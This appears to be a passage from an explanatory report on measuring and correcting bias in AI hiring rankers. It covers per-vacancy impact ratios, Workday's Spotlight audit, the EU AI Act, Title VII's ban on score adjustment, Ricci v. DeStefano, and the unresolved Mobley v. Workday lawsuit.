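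Pooling applicants across vacancies can give a misleading ratio even when calibrated pointwise scores share a common scale. If nursing applicants are suitable more often than others, most of them will score above the overall median, and the ratio will mainly reflect which jobs each group applies for. Comparing each applicant with the median for their own vacancy solves this problem.

The result of a bias analysis also depends on which vacancies it covers. Workday, which sells HR software, has a tool called Spotlight that grades applicants from A to D by how closely they match a job's requirements. This gives scores a more stable meaning than a pairwise loss does. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* describes an analysis of the company's own hiring in New York, in which the consultancy Secretariat found no evidence of disparate impact. But Secretariat left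 out applicants who hadn't reported their gender or race. It also included only the five job profiles with the most applications, so the result doesn't show how Spotlight treats applicants for jobs with fewer applications. Workday published the analysis for transparency, not to meet a legal duty.

### The EU's duties for recruitment systems

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among high-risk uses of AI. The Act regulates how companies build and use these systems, but sets no threshold like the four-fifths rule. A provider has to manage risks, examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep logs and make human oversight possible. An employer has to assign competent people to oversee the system and tell candidates it is being used.

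These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation has moved the date to December 2, 2027 without changing the duties. Europe's existing discrimination law applies in the meantime. It prohibits neutral practices that put a group at a particular disadvantage unless the employer can justify them. This test has no fixed ratio either.

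The Act's provisions on human oversight mention the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The experiment by Fabris and colleagues suggests that a notice won't be enough to prevent this, because participants who read that an AI had chosen the candidates behaved like the other participants. Showing full profiles helped a little more.

### Legal limits on correcting by group

Employers can't correct a bad ratio by adjusting scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Title VII has prohibited this since 1991, along with using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on those grounds. Congress was responding to the US Employment Service, which in the 1980s converted aptitude test scores into percentiles within each racial group before referring people to employers.

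That practice would give A1 and B1 the same percentile, and likewise A2 and B2, and A3 and B3. Breaking the ties by raw score gives the same order as DetGreedy. LinkedIn used separate score adjustments for men and women in profile recommendations. If an employer used such adjustments to rank applicants, they would look even more like the banned practice. The ban has no exception for adjustments that make scores more accurate.

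Whether a ranker counts as an "employment-related test" is unsettled. Ranking applicants resembles a test more than searching for people who haven't applied does. That kind of search, which LinkedIn's rule applies to, is closer to advertising a job.

The other main limit comes from the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven, Connecticut, held written and oral exams for promotion in its fire department and ranked candidates by score. City rules required each post to be filled from the top three names. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% each of Black and Hispanic candidates, an impact ratio of 0.59. The ten people eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were all white. Fearing a disparate-impact lawsuit, the city threw out the results, and a group of firefighters, nearly all of them white, sued.

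The Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. It held that an employer may take a race-conscious step like this only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The exam results failed the four-fifths test, but that was not enough, because the city could have defended the exams as job-related and had no strong evidence of an equally good alternative with less impact.

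Justice Scalia, writing only for himself, added that the disparate-impact rules might conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion builds on that view. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEO officials object that the department relies on a concurrence no other justice joined and ignores how the majority reconciled the two parts of the law.

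Employers still have some room for voluntary measures. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on affirmative action plans on June 30, 2026, but J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that this does not reverse the Supreme Court decisions in *Weber* and *Johnson*, which allowed some voluntary plans.

The 1991 ban doesn't mention age, and the Supreme Court held in 2004 that federal age law does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. A re-ranking rule that moves applicants over 40 up the list therefore carries less risk under federal law than one based on race or sex.

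### Is training safer than re-ranking?

Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo argue that DELTR, which adds an exposure penalty to the training loss, is legally safer than re-ranking. *Ricci* gives this some support. The majority objected to discarding results after people had taken the test, but accepted that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test that gives every group a fair opportunity. DELTR's penalty changes the scoring function before any new applicant is scored. DetGreedy re-ranks applicants who already have scores, so A2 can point to the exact step at which a B with a lower score took second place.

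The argument is weakest for DELTR as its developers tested it, with the protected attribute as an input. Such a model can score two identical CVs differently because one belongs to a woman, which is hard to distinguish from adding points. A developer can instead use the attribute only in the penalty, but has to accept any resulting loss of accuracy.

Even then, a plaintiff can argue that the developer chose the model because of its effect on each race or sex. The 1991 ban covers any alteration of results on those grounds and doesn't mention stages of software development. Timing also matters, because retraining a ranker after a bad audit, while people it has already scored wait for an answer, is closer to what New Haven did than building fairness into the first version is.

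A training penalty is also harder for outsiders to check. It shifts everyone's score a little, so no applicant can show what they lost, which may account for some of its legal safety. A re-ranking rule has a stated target, and an employer can log every swap and switch the rule off. Those records would help if a court asked whether the correction went further than necessary.

Some measures avoid the question because they treat everyone alike. An employer can break ties at random, widen the initial search, show full profiles and lengthen the shortlist without knowing anyone's group. But such measures may not close a large gap. In the European experiment, asking for three people instead of one raised the share chosen from the bottom half only from 23% to 26%.

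### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit against Workday, the company behind Spotlight, could settle some of these questions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from companies that use Workday's software. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections came within hours, and that his CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could reveal his race to a model that isn't given it. The plaintiffs say that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff. Workday denies this and says its tools use only qualifications.

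Judge Rita Lin has rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed the case to proceed on disparate impact. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she also found Workday could be liable as an agent of its customers, because they may have delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to its software. This matters for any vendor that sells a ranker and leaves the hiring decision to the employer.

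In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to go forward as a group action, although Workday had argued that employers use its tools differently. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* quotes her reasoning that if statistics can prove the net impact of a unified policy, differences between units do not defeat the initial case. Pooled evidence can therefore count in court, so pooling it correctly is more important.

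Lin let most of the newer claims proceed in June 2026, including one that the software uses gaps in employment as a sign of disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

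Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. Workday says that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these applicants, that recruiters at each employer make the decisions, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contain no ages. It adds that applicants report the same rejections and silence from both the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and the nearly 500 that had not.

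The comparison between employers covers only the experiences of people who joined a lawsuit, nearly all of whom were rejected or ignored. A comparison of rejection rates would be strong evidence. Both experiments also weaken the argument that recruiters make the decisions, because they found that the order of candidates affects whom people choose. Neither experiment tested Workday's software, though, and the plaintiffs still have to show what it did to their applications.

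Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The court has not yet decided whether Workday's tools disadvantaged anyone.
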